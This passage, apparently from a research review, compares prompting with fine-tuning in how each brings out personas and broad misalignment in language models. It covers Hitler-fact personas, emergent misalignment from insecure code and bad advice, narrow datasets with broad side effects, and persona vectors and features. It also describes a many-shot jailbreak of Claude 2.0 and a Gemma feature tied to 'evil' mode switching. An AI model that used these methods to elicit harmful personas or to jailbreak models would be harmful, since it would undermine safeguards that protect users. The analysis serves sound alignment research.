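The belief formula allows a rough comparison between demonstrations in the prompt and presentations in fine-tuning. Suppose that GPT-4.1 starts with log-odds of −5 for the persona, a probability of 0.7%, and that six demonstrations bring it to 0. Each demonstration then adds 0.83 on average. Fine-tuning reaches a rate of 71%, or log-odds of 0.9, after 180 presentations, so each presentation adds an average of 0.033. On these assumptions, one demonstration has the effect of about 25 presentations. The starting log-odds are a guess, but changing them to −10 only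 raises the ratio to about 28. The number of demonstrations, which comes from Llama's curve, matters more. If GPT-4.1 needed ten, the ratio would fall to about 15.

The same arithmetic suggests that each further presentation of the training examples has a smaller effect. The first two epochs raise the log-odds from −5 to 0.9 (71%), or about 3 per epoch. The next three raise them to 4.6 (99%), or 1.2 per epoch. With only 100 answers per measurement, the true rate behind the 99% could be anywhere from about 95% to 99.8%, but even 99.8% would give only 1.8 per epoch. Berczi and colleagues' equation for combining training and demonstrations doesn't specify how the training term grows. These two measurements suggest that it grows more slowly than the number of examples, as the demonstration term does.

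Berczi and colleagues trained on only one set size, so their results show that 90 facts are enough to produce the persona, but not whether fewer would work. Ten facts presented 18 times each would also make 180 presentations. They might work nearly as well, since a few facts are enough to identify Hitler in a prompt. But the model might instead memorise the ten answers without adopting the persona. A higher learning rate could also reduce the number of presentations needed.

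### Conflicting results on ordinary tasks

More experiments compare prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, where answers are easy to score. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks without instructions, using the same pool of examples for either prompting or full fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on new questions.

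| Examples available and method | 2B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, prompting | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| 30, fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| About 150, prompting | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| About 150, fine-tuning | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |

With 30 examples, prompting outperformed fine-tuning for all three models. With about 150, fine-tuning led by 8 to 13 percentage points because the prompted models had hardly improved. On individual tasks, fine-tuning often overtook prompting between 10 and 100 examples. The figures slightly overstate prompting's performance, since each is the best result from trying several numbers of demonstrations.

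The crossover point depends on how well the fine-tuning works. With only 30 examples, LoRA raised the 9B model's accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1%, which put training ahead of prompting. Training choices alone can remove most of fine-tuning's advantage. With about 150 examples, the accuracy of full fine-tuning dropped from 69.7% to 60.2% when Bornschein and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all tasks instead of choosing them for each. Accuracy rose back to 68.1% with these shared settings when they drew training batches at random instead of introducing the examples one after another.

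Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, report a seemingly contrary result on mathematics problems, where three demonstrations gave the same accuracy as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. With more data, accuracy kept rising with fine-tuning but fell with prompting. In a separate test of two models built for long prompts, accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 demonstrations.

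The two results conflict less than they appear to, because both show that prompting gets most of its benefit from a few examples and that fine-tuning benefits more from additional ones. They differ on how many examples fine-tuning needs to catch up, and the tasks probably explain much of this difference. A language model already has considerable mathematical ability before it is given any examples, so three worked solutions may be enough to show it the expected form of an answer, while training on thousands more can improve its mathematics only gradually. Several of Bornschein and colleagues' tasks instead require the model to work out an unfamiliar procedure or set of labels without instructions.

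The parity task is an extreme case. The model reads 20 zeros and ones and has to produce "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Gemma-2 27B got every sequence right after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, but at most 2% right without fine-tuning when given 300 demonstrations in its prompt. In translation from English into Kurdish, where the models could already draw on pretraining, additional examples made little difference with either method.

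Bornschein and colleagues compare accuracy at equal numbers of examples, whereas Hu and colleagues' ratio of 3 to 5,000 compares the numbers of examples needed for equal accuracy. When both curves of accuracy against number of examples are nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy can correspond to thousands of examples. A slight rise or fall in one curve would change the ratio a lot, so it can't be used as a general conversion between demonstrations and training examples.

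### A controlled test with artificial languages

With natural tasks, it is hard to tell how much a model already knew. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by inventing languages, each a set of strings (of digits, for instance) that follow a hidden grammar. They gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights the same strings either in the prompt or as training data, without instructions. For fine-tuning, they updated all the weights for up to 50 epochs and used the best epoch. For prompting, they repeated the set of strings up to 16 times and used the best number of repetitions.

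Ghosh and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned models by testing whether each gave a lower loss to valid strings than to invalid ones that differed by a single edit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Directly comparing the models' losses on new strings would be misleading, because a prompted model and a fine-tuned model can assign different probabilities for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

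With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompted models varied much more. With up to 32 demonstrations, their average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Given the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and its lead grew with more strings, though prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Prompting did worst when the language used tokens that were rare in the model's pretraining data.

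Fine-tuned models usually needed several epochs to reach their best score, with a median of 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models, but repeating the demonstrations in a prompt made performance worse. Showing each example the same number of times in fine-tuning and prompting would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared how well the same model predicted individual strings after prompting and after fine-tuning. The losses were positively correlated, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew and the models learned the language better. This supports the view that prompting and fine-tuning work differently, at least for learning a new grammar. It is weaker evidence about personas, which already appear in the pretraining data.

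They argue that many earlier comparisons conflict because researchers gave the two methods different numbers of examples, used models of different sizes or trained for too few epochs. Their own comparison equalises the data but not the computation, and it leaves out instruction-tuned models and LoRA.

### Four demonstrations against 160 answers

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviours, but with very unequal numbers of examples. It tests 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights on nine behaviours. Four are traits (answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic). Three are simple transformations of the input, such as copying it or returning its last word. The other two are arbitrary mappings (a cipher that replaces the first letter, and a lookup table that assigns a word to each letter of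 the alphabet). The table below gives the average gain over the unadapted model on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Behaviour | Four demonstrations | LoRA trained on 160 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Simple transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Arbitrary mappings | 0.02 | 0.87 |

LoRA was trained on 40 times as many unique examples. Its 300 steps at the default batch size of four also amounted to 1,200 example presentations. The amount of data alone could therefore explain its higher scores on traits and transformations.

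The scoring also exaggerates the gap on two of the traits. For the pirate and the critic, the score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which the same model wrote when told to play the character. LoRA trains the model on answers of this kind, so it learns to reproduce their wording. A prompted model can play the character equally well in different words and score lower. Demonstrations raised the pirate score by only 0.11, but Gröger and colleagues read answers from ten models and found pirate language in 36 to 99% of the answers from nine of them.

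The averages also combine very different results from different models. On traits, demonstrations produced no gain for Qwen2.5-0.5B but a gain of 0.56 for the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, close to LoRA's 0.61. Four demonstrations can shift a capable model's behaviour nearly as much as 160 training examples if the model can already produce that behaviour.

In another experiment in the same paper, Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA on only eight examples, which is closer to the four demonstrations used in prompting. Across four small models, LoRA kept 71% of its gain from 80 examples on traits and 66% on transformations. These scores come from new inputs, so the models had not just memorised the eight answers. In the main comparison, which used 160 examples, LoRA's average gains for the same models were 0.56 on traits and 0.93 on transformations. If 80 examples have about the same effect as 160,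 eight would give gains of roughly 0.40 and 0.61, compared with 0.20 and 0.58 from four demonstrations. With a handful of unique examples each, the two methods are therefore about even on transformations, although training presents its examples many times. Training stays ahead on traits, but the word-overlap score accounts for some of that lead.

The arbitrary mappings are different, because a lack of information cannot explain why prompting failed. Four examples cover only a few of the 26 letters, but the models gained almost nothing even when the researchers put the complete table in the prompt. Fine-tuning could teach the mapping, but only the entries in the training set. A model trained with LoRA on eight of the 26 entries in the word table answered 48% of questions about those eight and none about the other 18. For mappings like these, the training set has to include every entry the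 model will need.

How well demonstrations work therefore seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2-7B's training. They tried to produce 100 behaviours, mostly answering in particular languages, with either two demonstrations or LoRA trained on 160 questions. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the demonstrations produced 24 of the behaviours and LoRA produced 84. In the finished instruction-tuned model, the same numbers of examples produced 82 with demonstrations and 90 to 91 with LoRA.

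This fits the rapid effect of the Hitler facts, since GPT-4.1 had already learned a lot about Hitler in pretraining. It does not explain why the archaic bird names bring out a persona after fine-tuning but not when used as in-context examples, since that persona must also come from pretraining.

### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning would use one model checkpoint and one pool of examples, with the same wording and conversation format for both methods. For each number of unique examples, say 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, the researchers would put a random sample of that size in the prompt and train a fresh copy of the model on the same sample. Both versions would answer the same questions, and the same judge would score their answers using the same threshold. Repeating this with several samples, example orders and training runs would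 show how much of any difference is due to chance.

Showing each example equally often in prompting and fine-tuning would put one method at a disadvantage, so it is better to vary the number of repetitions. Researchers could train on each sample for 1, 2, 5 and 20 epochs at several learning rates and report all the results. If they wanted a single best setting, they would have to choose it using questions kept separate from the final test, and choose the arrangement of the prompt the same way. Each method would also need a control with harmless examples of equal length, since long prompts and fine-tuning can both change behaviour regardless of content.

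For personas, log-odds would be a better measure than the percentage of answers, which can hide early shifts. The experiment should also test several personas with the same training settings. If prompting and fine-tuning update the same belief, a persona that needs more in-context examples should also need more training, and one curve relating the number of examples to the amount of training should fit all the personas. If that relationship varied widely between personas, as the bird names suggest it might, a single belief would not be enough to explain the effects of both methods.

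## How far the shift spreads beyond the examples

Counting examples cannot show whether a narrow lesson, such as the archaic bird names, affects answers to unrelated questions at all. On the belief view, in-context examples and fine-tuning should spread the lesson about equally far. On the opposing view, fine-tuning should mainly affect inputs that resemble the training data, as the distance correlations of Li and colleagues suggest, while a prompt should set a role for every topic.

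### Demonstrations from one topic or several

Anil and colleagues tested how far the effect of demonstrations spreads by asking Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after demonstrations from other categories of harmful request. Demonstrations of discriminatory content alone did not make the model comply. Demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations of deception. The pattern was the same for most of the categories they tested.

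So a prompt does not automatically set a role for all topics. The result fits if the model considers three hypotheses, namely an assistant that refuses harmful requests, one that complies with all of them, and one that complies with only one kind. Without the third, discriminatory answers would be good evidence for general compliance, which doesn't fit the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the narrow exception has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and general compliance a prior of 1 in 10,000. Demonstrations from one topic fit both equally well. They can rule out the ordinary assistant, but however many there are, the narrow exception stays 100 times more probable than general compliance, whose probability levels off at about 1%. Demonstrations from three topics would require three separate exceptions, which have a joint prior of 1 in a million if they are independent. General compliance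 is then 100 times more probable than the exceptions, and its probability approaches 99%.

Similarity to the final request could also explain the result. A varied set of demonstrations is more likely than a set about discrimination to contain something close to deception. Researchers could test this by comparing narrow and varied sets that are equally dissimilar to the final request.

A small experiment on harmless tasks supports the idea that demonstrations have less effect when they fit several rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) used prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations, each a pair such as a country and a sport or a company and a person. Some demonstrations fitted several rules, while others fitted only one. With the same test questions and number of demonstrations, the unambiguous ones gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and their advantage generally grew with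 the number of demonstrations.

The harmless facts about Hitler are narrow in that they all concern one man, but they range over topics as varied as his birthplace, habits and taste in music. In follow-up work with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models took on the persona in half their answers after 3 to 10 such facts. The models also answered as that person on questions the facts did not cover, and how misaligned they became depended on the persona.

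A model that takes on a persona's name does not always take on the rest of the persona. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 90 to 102 biographical facts to checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo3-32B, an open model. After 2 trillion tokens, every checkpoint named Hitler about 90% of the time, but accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also had inconsistent effects, making some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less so. If in-context examples and fine-tuning rely on the same representation of a persona, they should tend to fail at the same checkpoints, which researchers could test with these models.

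### Datasets that spread only through training

The three datasets that failed as prompts for Berczi and colleagues cover German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names. All three come from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), where fine-tuning on such narrow data had broad effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists personas from past eras and a pro-Israel slant among those effects. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used a model fine-tuned on the German cities, whose behaviour had changed well beyond the topic of the training data.

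Ordinary-looking training sets other than the bird names can also have unexpected side effects. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for such sets, each with about 150 questions and answers, and tested them by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The search produced 6,575 sets that raised the rate of one of eight target behaviours, such as speaking as if in the nineteenth century. Of the sets for that persona, 85% also had a detectable effect on all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights. However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

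Berczi and colleagues attribute the failures in the prompt to the lack of a coherent persona from pretraining, but as noted earlier, this cannot be the whole explanation. Alternatively, the model may not need a persona to predict the answers in these prompts. After a few demonstrations, it can infer the rule "use the old name for the bird" from the prompt, and this rule predicts every further answer. No such rule works for the Hitler facts, because a favourite composer does not help the model predict a dog's name unless it works out whose life is being described. In fine-tuning, each training example normally appears without the others, so the prompt contains no pattern to continue. Training has to change the weights so that the old name becomes likely after an ordinary question, and a general shift towards the nineteenth century is one way to do that.

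Wen and colleagues show that models sometimes take such shortcuts. They gave models arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these questions right at one checkpoint, 0% at the next and about 82% at the one after that. The experiment tested base models on arithmetic, so it shows only that a pattern in the prompt can displace the intended task, not that this happened with the bird names.

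The model's inference about the user's intention may also matter. In a reply to a reader, Berczi wrote that models given biographical facts infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona, then try to work out which one. First-person answers about a birthplace and parents suggest impersonation, but questions about birds do not. This would explain the failures without assuming that prompted personas are always shallow. *Personascope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports that for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, a two-sentence persona description in the system prompt took hold at least as deeply as fine-tuning did. One commenter doubted this, citing earlier work in which prompted personas held up much worse under adversarial questions.

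A prompt that mixes bird names with other signs of the period, such as old prices, the number of states and the latest inventions, would help distinguish the two explanations. No narrow rule would cover all the answers, so under the rival explanation the nineteenth-century voice should appear. If it did not, the persona would probably be too weak for prompting to bring out.

### Why training can affect every conversation

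Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* why a trained behaviour so often spreads beyond the setting it was trained in. On their account, the default assistant, which answers when there is no special system prompt, also influences the model under every other prompt. Training in a setting close to the default changes the default assistant and so affects all conversations, while training under an unusual system prompt mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

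One study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, including sycophancy and constant mentions of goblins, each time under one of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. It measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before training, it measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from the default. The further a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

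An intervention supports the view that a trained behaviour spreads further when the model's behaviour under the training prompt is closer to its default. The researchers first trained a model to answer under a playful system prompt as it would with no system prompt, and then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. The narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. When the trained behaviour was mentioning goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so closeness to the default is one influence among several.

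This account helps explain why a nineteenth-century voice learned in training would turn up in unrelated conversations, but not why training on old bird names produces that voice when the model could have learned only to use the names.

### One field or four in training

Training on narrow data often changes a model's behaviour in other fields too. In the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, models trained to be sycophantic about legal questions were sycophantic about finance, security and sport at nearly the same rate. Unsafe advice spread less evenly. When the relationship between fields was used to predict the behaviour of a model left out of the fit, it typically explained 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, carried unsafe advice from extreme sports to medicine much less readily than the others did.

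Nadaf tested whether variety in harmful training data adds to its effect when the total amount stays the same. Nadaf trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, and another on an equally varied mixture of harmless data. Nadaf also trained a separate LoRA adapter on each field's share of the harmful data and added the four together without further training, to measure how much of the effect comes from simply combining what is learned from each field.

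The main measure was the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers to questions outside the training fields. It rose by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) after training on the harmful mixture, 115.6 with the four separate additions combined and 115.2 after the harmless mixture. The harmful mixture therefore raised it by about 13 nats more than either of the others. Nadaf concludes that spreading a fixed budget over more fields increases broad misalignment instead of diluting it.

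The extra effect is only a tenth of the total rise, and it depends on the measure. Training also raised the log-probability of good answers. After Nadaf subtracted this rise, the harmful mixture was still 6.3 nats above the harmless one, but 9.2 nats below the combined additions. Ratings of the models' answers are also inconclusive. The model trained on all four fields gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one field, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only code and financial advice gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time.

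On this evidence, variety matters much more in prompts than in training. In Anil and colleagues' test, narrow prompts had no effect and varied ones had the full effect, whereas in Nadaf's, training on one field already had an effect and variety added only a little. But the experiments used different models and behaviours. Anil and colleagues counted harmful answers, so a narrow prompt could have shifted the log-odds without changing the count. Nadaf also found that the effect of a single field levels off almost immediately, which leaves little room for variety to increase it. A better comparison would test prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples, drawn from one field and from four, at several sample sizes, and measure log-odds each time.

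If the difference holds up, the belief view has to account for it. In the example with invented priors, narrow data cannot favour general compliance over a narrow exception, whether the data are demonstrations or training examples. Something else would have to make training produce the general change. Drake and Eberstadt's suggestion that a harmful persona is a shortcut to a lower loss would explain this, but it concerns which changes to the weights are easy to make, not what the examples are evidence for.

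### Behaviours linked by earlier training

In these experiments, pretraining had already determined which traits go together. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created their own links between traits, which lets us test whether a behaviour spreads along them. They invented three characters with two traits each. One loves owls and acacia trees, another studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and the third explains science like a playful rubber duck while discouraging human friendships.

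For each character, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 invented documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two traits. After both stages, the other trait appeared in 23 to 93% of answers to questions designed to elicit it. For instance, a model fine-tuned on answers expressing a love of owls also named the acacia as its favourite tree. After training on the documents alone, this trait appeared in 0% of answers. The 1,000 question-and-answer pairs had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the documents.

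The spread was also selective. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen on a similar trait that the documents did not mention, such as a love of cats or an interest in chemistry, the linked trait appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49 to 93% when they trained it on the trait from the documents. Some of this selectivity may come from the documents. The description behind the owl documents said that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the model may have learned when not to show the linked trait as well as when to show it.

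Links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. A model then trained only on the rubber-duck style recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned that style and whisky together. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

Prompting for one trait also brought out the other trait linked to it in the documents. Hahm and colleagues gave models that had read the documents a system prompt asking for the first trait, without mentioning the second. The second trait appeared in 45 to 56% of answers, compared with 0% for models that had not read the documents. This strongly supports the claim that prompting and fine-tuning draw on the same learned associations between traits. It also shows that prompting can bring out a persona that isn't famous, since 1,000 documents about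 an invented character were enough. However, the prompts contained instructions rather than examples. A closer comparison with fine-tuning would fill the prompt with answers that praise owls and then ask the model about trees.

### What the failed datasets imply for a shared belief

In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, both in-context examples and fine-tuning produced the linked trait, but with the bird names only fine-tuning did. The earlier estimate from the Hitler facts gives a rough check on whether 90 demonstrations were too few. If one demonstration had the effect of 15 to 25 training presentations for every persona, 90 demonstrations would match about 1,350 to 2,250 presentations, or 9 to 15 epochs on 150 examples. If a shorter training run on bird names brings out the nineteenth-century voice, the ratio must differ between personas, and an account that assumes a single belief with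 a fixed ratio is wrong.

A more sensitive test of the null result would also help, because log-odds can rise well before behaviour changes. Researchers could measure the probability the model gives to nineteenth-century answers as the number of bird names in the prompt grows. If that probability rose steadily, the examples would be shifting the model, but too weakly to change its behaviour. If it stayed flat, but training on the same names raised it, the examples in the prompt would not be acting as evidence for the persona at all.

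A flat result would not rule out every version of the belief view. The model could choose from the same set of personas in prompting and fine-tuning but weigh them against different alternatives. In a prompt, a narrow rule is an easy alternative because the model can copy it from the demonstrations, while in fine-tuning the rule has to compete with any other weight change that lowers the loss. Berczi and colleagues' equation would then need a separate term for the alternatives in each method, and it could no longer predict the effect of a prompt from the effect of training on the same examples.

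Three failed datasets are too few to decide between these versions. Ye and colleagues' collection would allow a much larger test, because its sets of 150 examples should fit in many models' context windows. They have already asked three strong models to read the sets and pick the side effect from a list of eight behaviours, and all three picked the wrong one for 20% of the sets. But that task was to predict another model's behaviour, which is different from answering with the examples in the prompt. A more direct test would place each set in the prompt of the same model that showed the effect after fine-tuning. This would show how often in-context examples and fine-tuning shift behaviour beyond the examples in the same way, and whether the exceptions are mostly sets that a narrow rule can explain.

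## Whether both routes move the same internal directions

Matching answers are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, so researchers also compare how each route changes the model's activations. Most of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from experiments on personas, while the most detailed evidence against it comes from experiments on styles and simple tasks.

### Persona vectors

The persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 allow a direct comparison, because one vector can measure both routes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to build one. For a trait such as evil, researchers write one instruction that brings the trait out and another that suppresses it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and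 the researchers discard answers that fail on either score. At one layer, they average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each instruction, and subtract:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

The projection of an activation h onto this vector, h·v/|v|, measures how far the activation lies in the direction of the trait. Researchers can study demonstrations by comparing the projection just before the model answers across prompts with different numbers of examples. They can study fine-tuning by running the same questions through the model before and after training and projecting the difference in activations onto the vector. Chen and colleagues applied their vectors to both routes and found that, in each, a larger projection was associated with stronger expression of the trait.

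The belief view predicts this, but it is weak evidence that the two shifts are the same, because a persona vector is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If demonstrations and fine-tuning each shift the activations with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the vector, and the remaining parts of the two shifts are perpendicular to each other, both shifts clearly point towards the trait, but their cosine similarity to each other is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

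If both routes select among existing characters, the directions should exist before either route is applied. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, using four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). A model at this stage cannot follow instructions, so they described a character in the third person and asked what that character would do. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method cannot detect them until the model can write coherent text. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

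Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant model, so the developers' later training did not create the directions from nothing. Training on human preferences did weaken the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy. The earliest vectors brought out the same traits as the vectors from the end of pretraining, even though the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.3. Directions that are far from parallel can therefore affect behaviour in much the same way, so a low cosine similarity between the directions for prompting and training does not by itself show that the two methods work differently.

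### Features that both routes activate

Researchers can use a persona vector to look only for a trait they have chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues searched more broadly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and a feature's activation is the size of its contribution to the sum. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features and was applied to a middle layer of GPT-4o.

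They ran the 44 evaluation questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was the direction for toxic characters described earlier, which activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining texts. Its rise in activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

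The same feature is strongly active when a user tries to jailbreak the model by telling it to adopt a persona. This is some of the most direct evidence that a prompt and a training run can activate the same persona representation. However, these prompts explicitly assigned a role, so it remains to be shown that narrow demonstrations, such as insecure code, also activate the feature.

The feature's activation can also rise before behaviour changes. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the activation had risen substantially, but the misalignment rate was still 0%. This fits the belief view, in which log-odds can rise a long way before answers change.

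Other results are harder to explain by a single belief about one harmful character. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, whereas subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. If the model holds beliefs about speakers, it must distinguish several harmful or mocking ones, and different training sets shift it towards different mixtures of them.

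In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They compared a copy of each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. Training on harmful advice raised features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, one of the raised features responds to attempts to switch the model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering the model with this feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

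Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features, to find out what the features represent. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or coercive control, and often came from blogs and fan pages. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject. These matches don't show which texts created the features, because the documents came from a public collection that resembles the models' undisclosed pretraining data, and nobody retrained a model without those documents.

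Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Even after a language model had cleaned them up and paired them with suitable questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 5%, and many answers became incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0%, so the content mattered as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role. If so, an answer in the usual chat format would do this more effectively than a story about a villain.

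### A subspace found before fine-tuning

The features above were selected because fine-tuning had changed them. Nadaf instead found the persona directions before fine-tuning, so that experiment, summarised near the start, is a stronger test of whether training uses directions already present in the model.

Nadaf first gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with its weights frozen, identical answers to process under system prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful, so any difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf averaged the difference over the answer's tokens, repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions, and extracted the four directions that captured most of the variation. These directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be made by combining them.

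Nadaf built one such subspace for each of code, medicine, finance and sport. Their average overlap was 0.513 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represented recklessness in similar ways across fields before any harmful training. About 82% of the subspaces' common core lay outside a core built in the same way from contrasts in style, so the directions did not only reflect writing style.

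To remove a subspace from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies in it:

h ← h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf did this at three layers throughout fine-tuning, which produced the fall from 27.7% to 0.0% reported earlier, while removing a random subspace made no real difference.

Nadaf also tried the opposite intervention, adding the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful training. As more was added, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any strength. The persona directions can therefore produce broad misalignment without harmful training, and misalignment did not form when they were unavailable during training.

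These directions matter less once training is over. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. Training may have created other ways to produce the harmful answers, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

A persona direction in the activations need not appear as the same direction in the weight updates. Nadaf prevented the trained weight matrices from changing along the persona subspace but let the activations vary freely. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an unfiltered run. Both runs trained fewer matrices than the main experiment, so their rates can be compared with each other but not with that experiment's. Weight changes outside the subspace can apparently still push activations into it. If so, demonstrations, which change no weights, might also reach it by another path.

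Nadaf also examined the first update of fine-tuning. Training on the same insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers when the request gave no innocent reason for the code than when it presented the code as educational. This agrees with the belief view, in which an innocent explanation weakens the evidence for a malicious author. But the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both versions, and after accounting for the size of the update, harmless conversations pushed in that direction more strongly than insecure code did, so most of the initial movement has nothing to do with the author's intent.

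These results come from one model with 14 billion weights, trained with LoRA. The model had already been through its developer's post-training, so the experiment does not show whether pretraining or post-training created the subspace. The random control matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's normal activity they carry. The subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's assistant character, but removing only the non-overlapping part still brought misalignment to 0.0%.

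The largest uncertainty is whether the removal blocked a harmful persona specifically or left the model unable to represent any bad character. After the removal, the share of answers showing the narrow bad behaviour that the training data taught fell from 90.2% to zero. The judge scored this behaviour on the same alignment scale as broad misalignment, so a general rise in alignment scores would lower the measured rates of both.

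### Demonstrations and LoRA layer by layer

Gröger and colleagues made a more detailed comparison of the two routes, using the same 18 models and nine behaviours in which four demonstrations had lower average gains than LoRA. For a query x, let h(x) be the activation at some layer when the model has just read the query, and let h′(x) be the activation after fine-tuning or with demonstrations in front of the query. The change is

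F(x) = h′(x) − h(x).

The shared component, F̄, is the average of F(x) over many queries, and the remainder, F(x) − F̄, depends on the query. For example, if two queries have the changes (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shared component is (3, 0) and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared component accounts for 90% of the average squared length of these changes.

LoRA changes the activations in nearly the same way for every query. Over the nine behaviours, the average cosine similarity between the change for a single query and the component shared across queries was 0.84, and the shared component accounted for 71% of the changes' squared length. Gröger and colleagues trained a "shift adapter", which learns one vector per layer and adds it to every input. On 17 ordinary tasks, its accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

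If a fixed vector can do almost everything that LoRA does, it is more plausible to treat fine-tuning and steering alike, as Berczi and colleagues do in their equation, where each adds a constant to a persona's log-odds. This evidence is indirect, because Gröger and colleagues did not measure the log-odds of personas, and later layers can turn the same added vector into different effects on different inputs.

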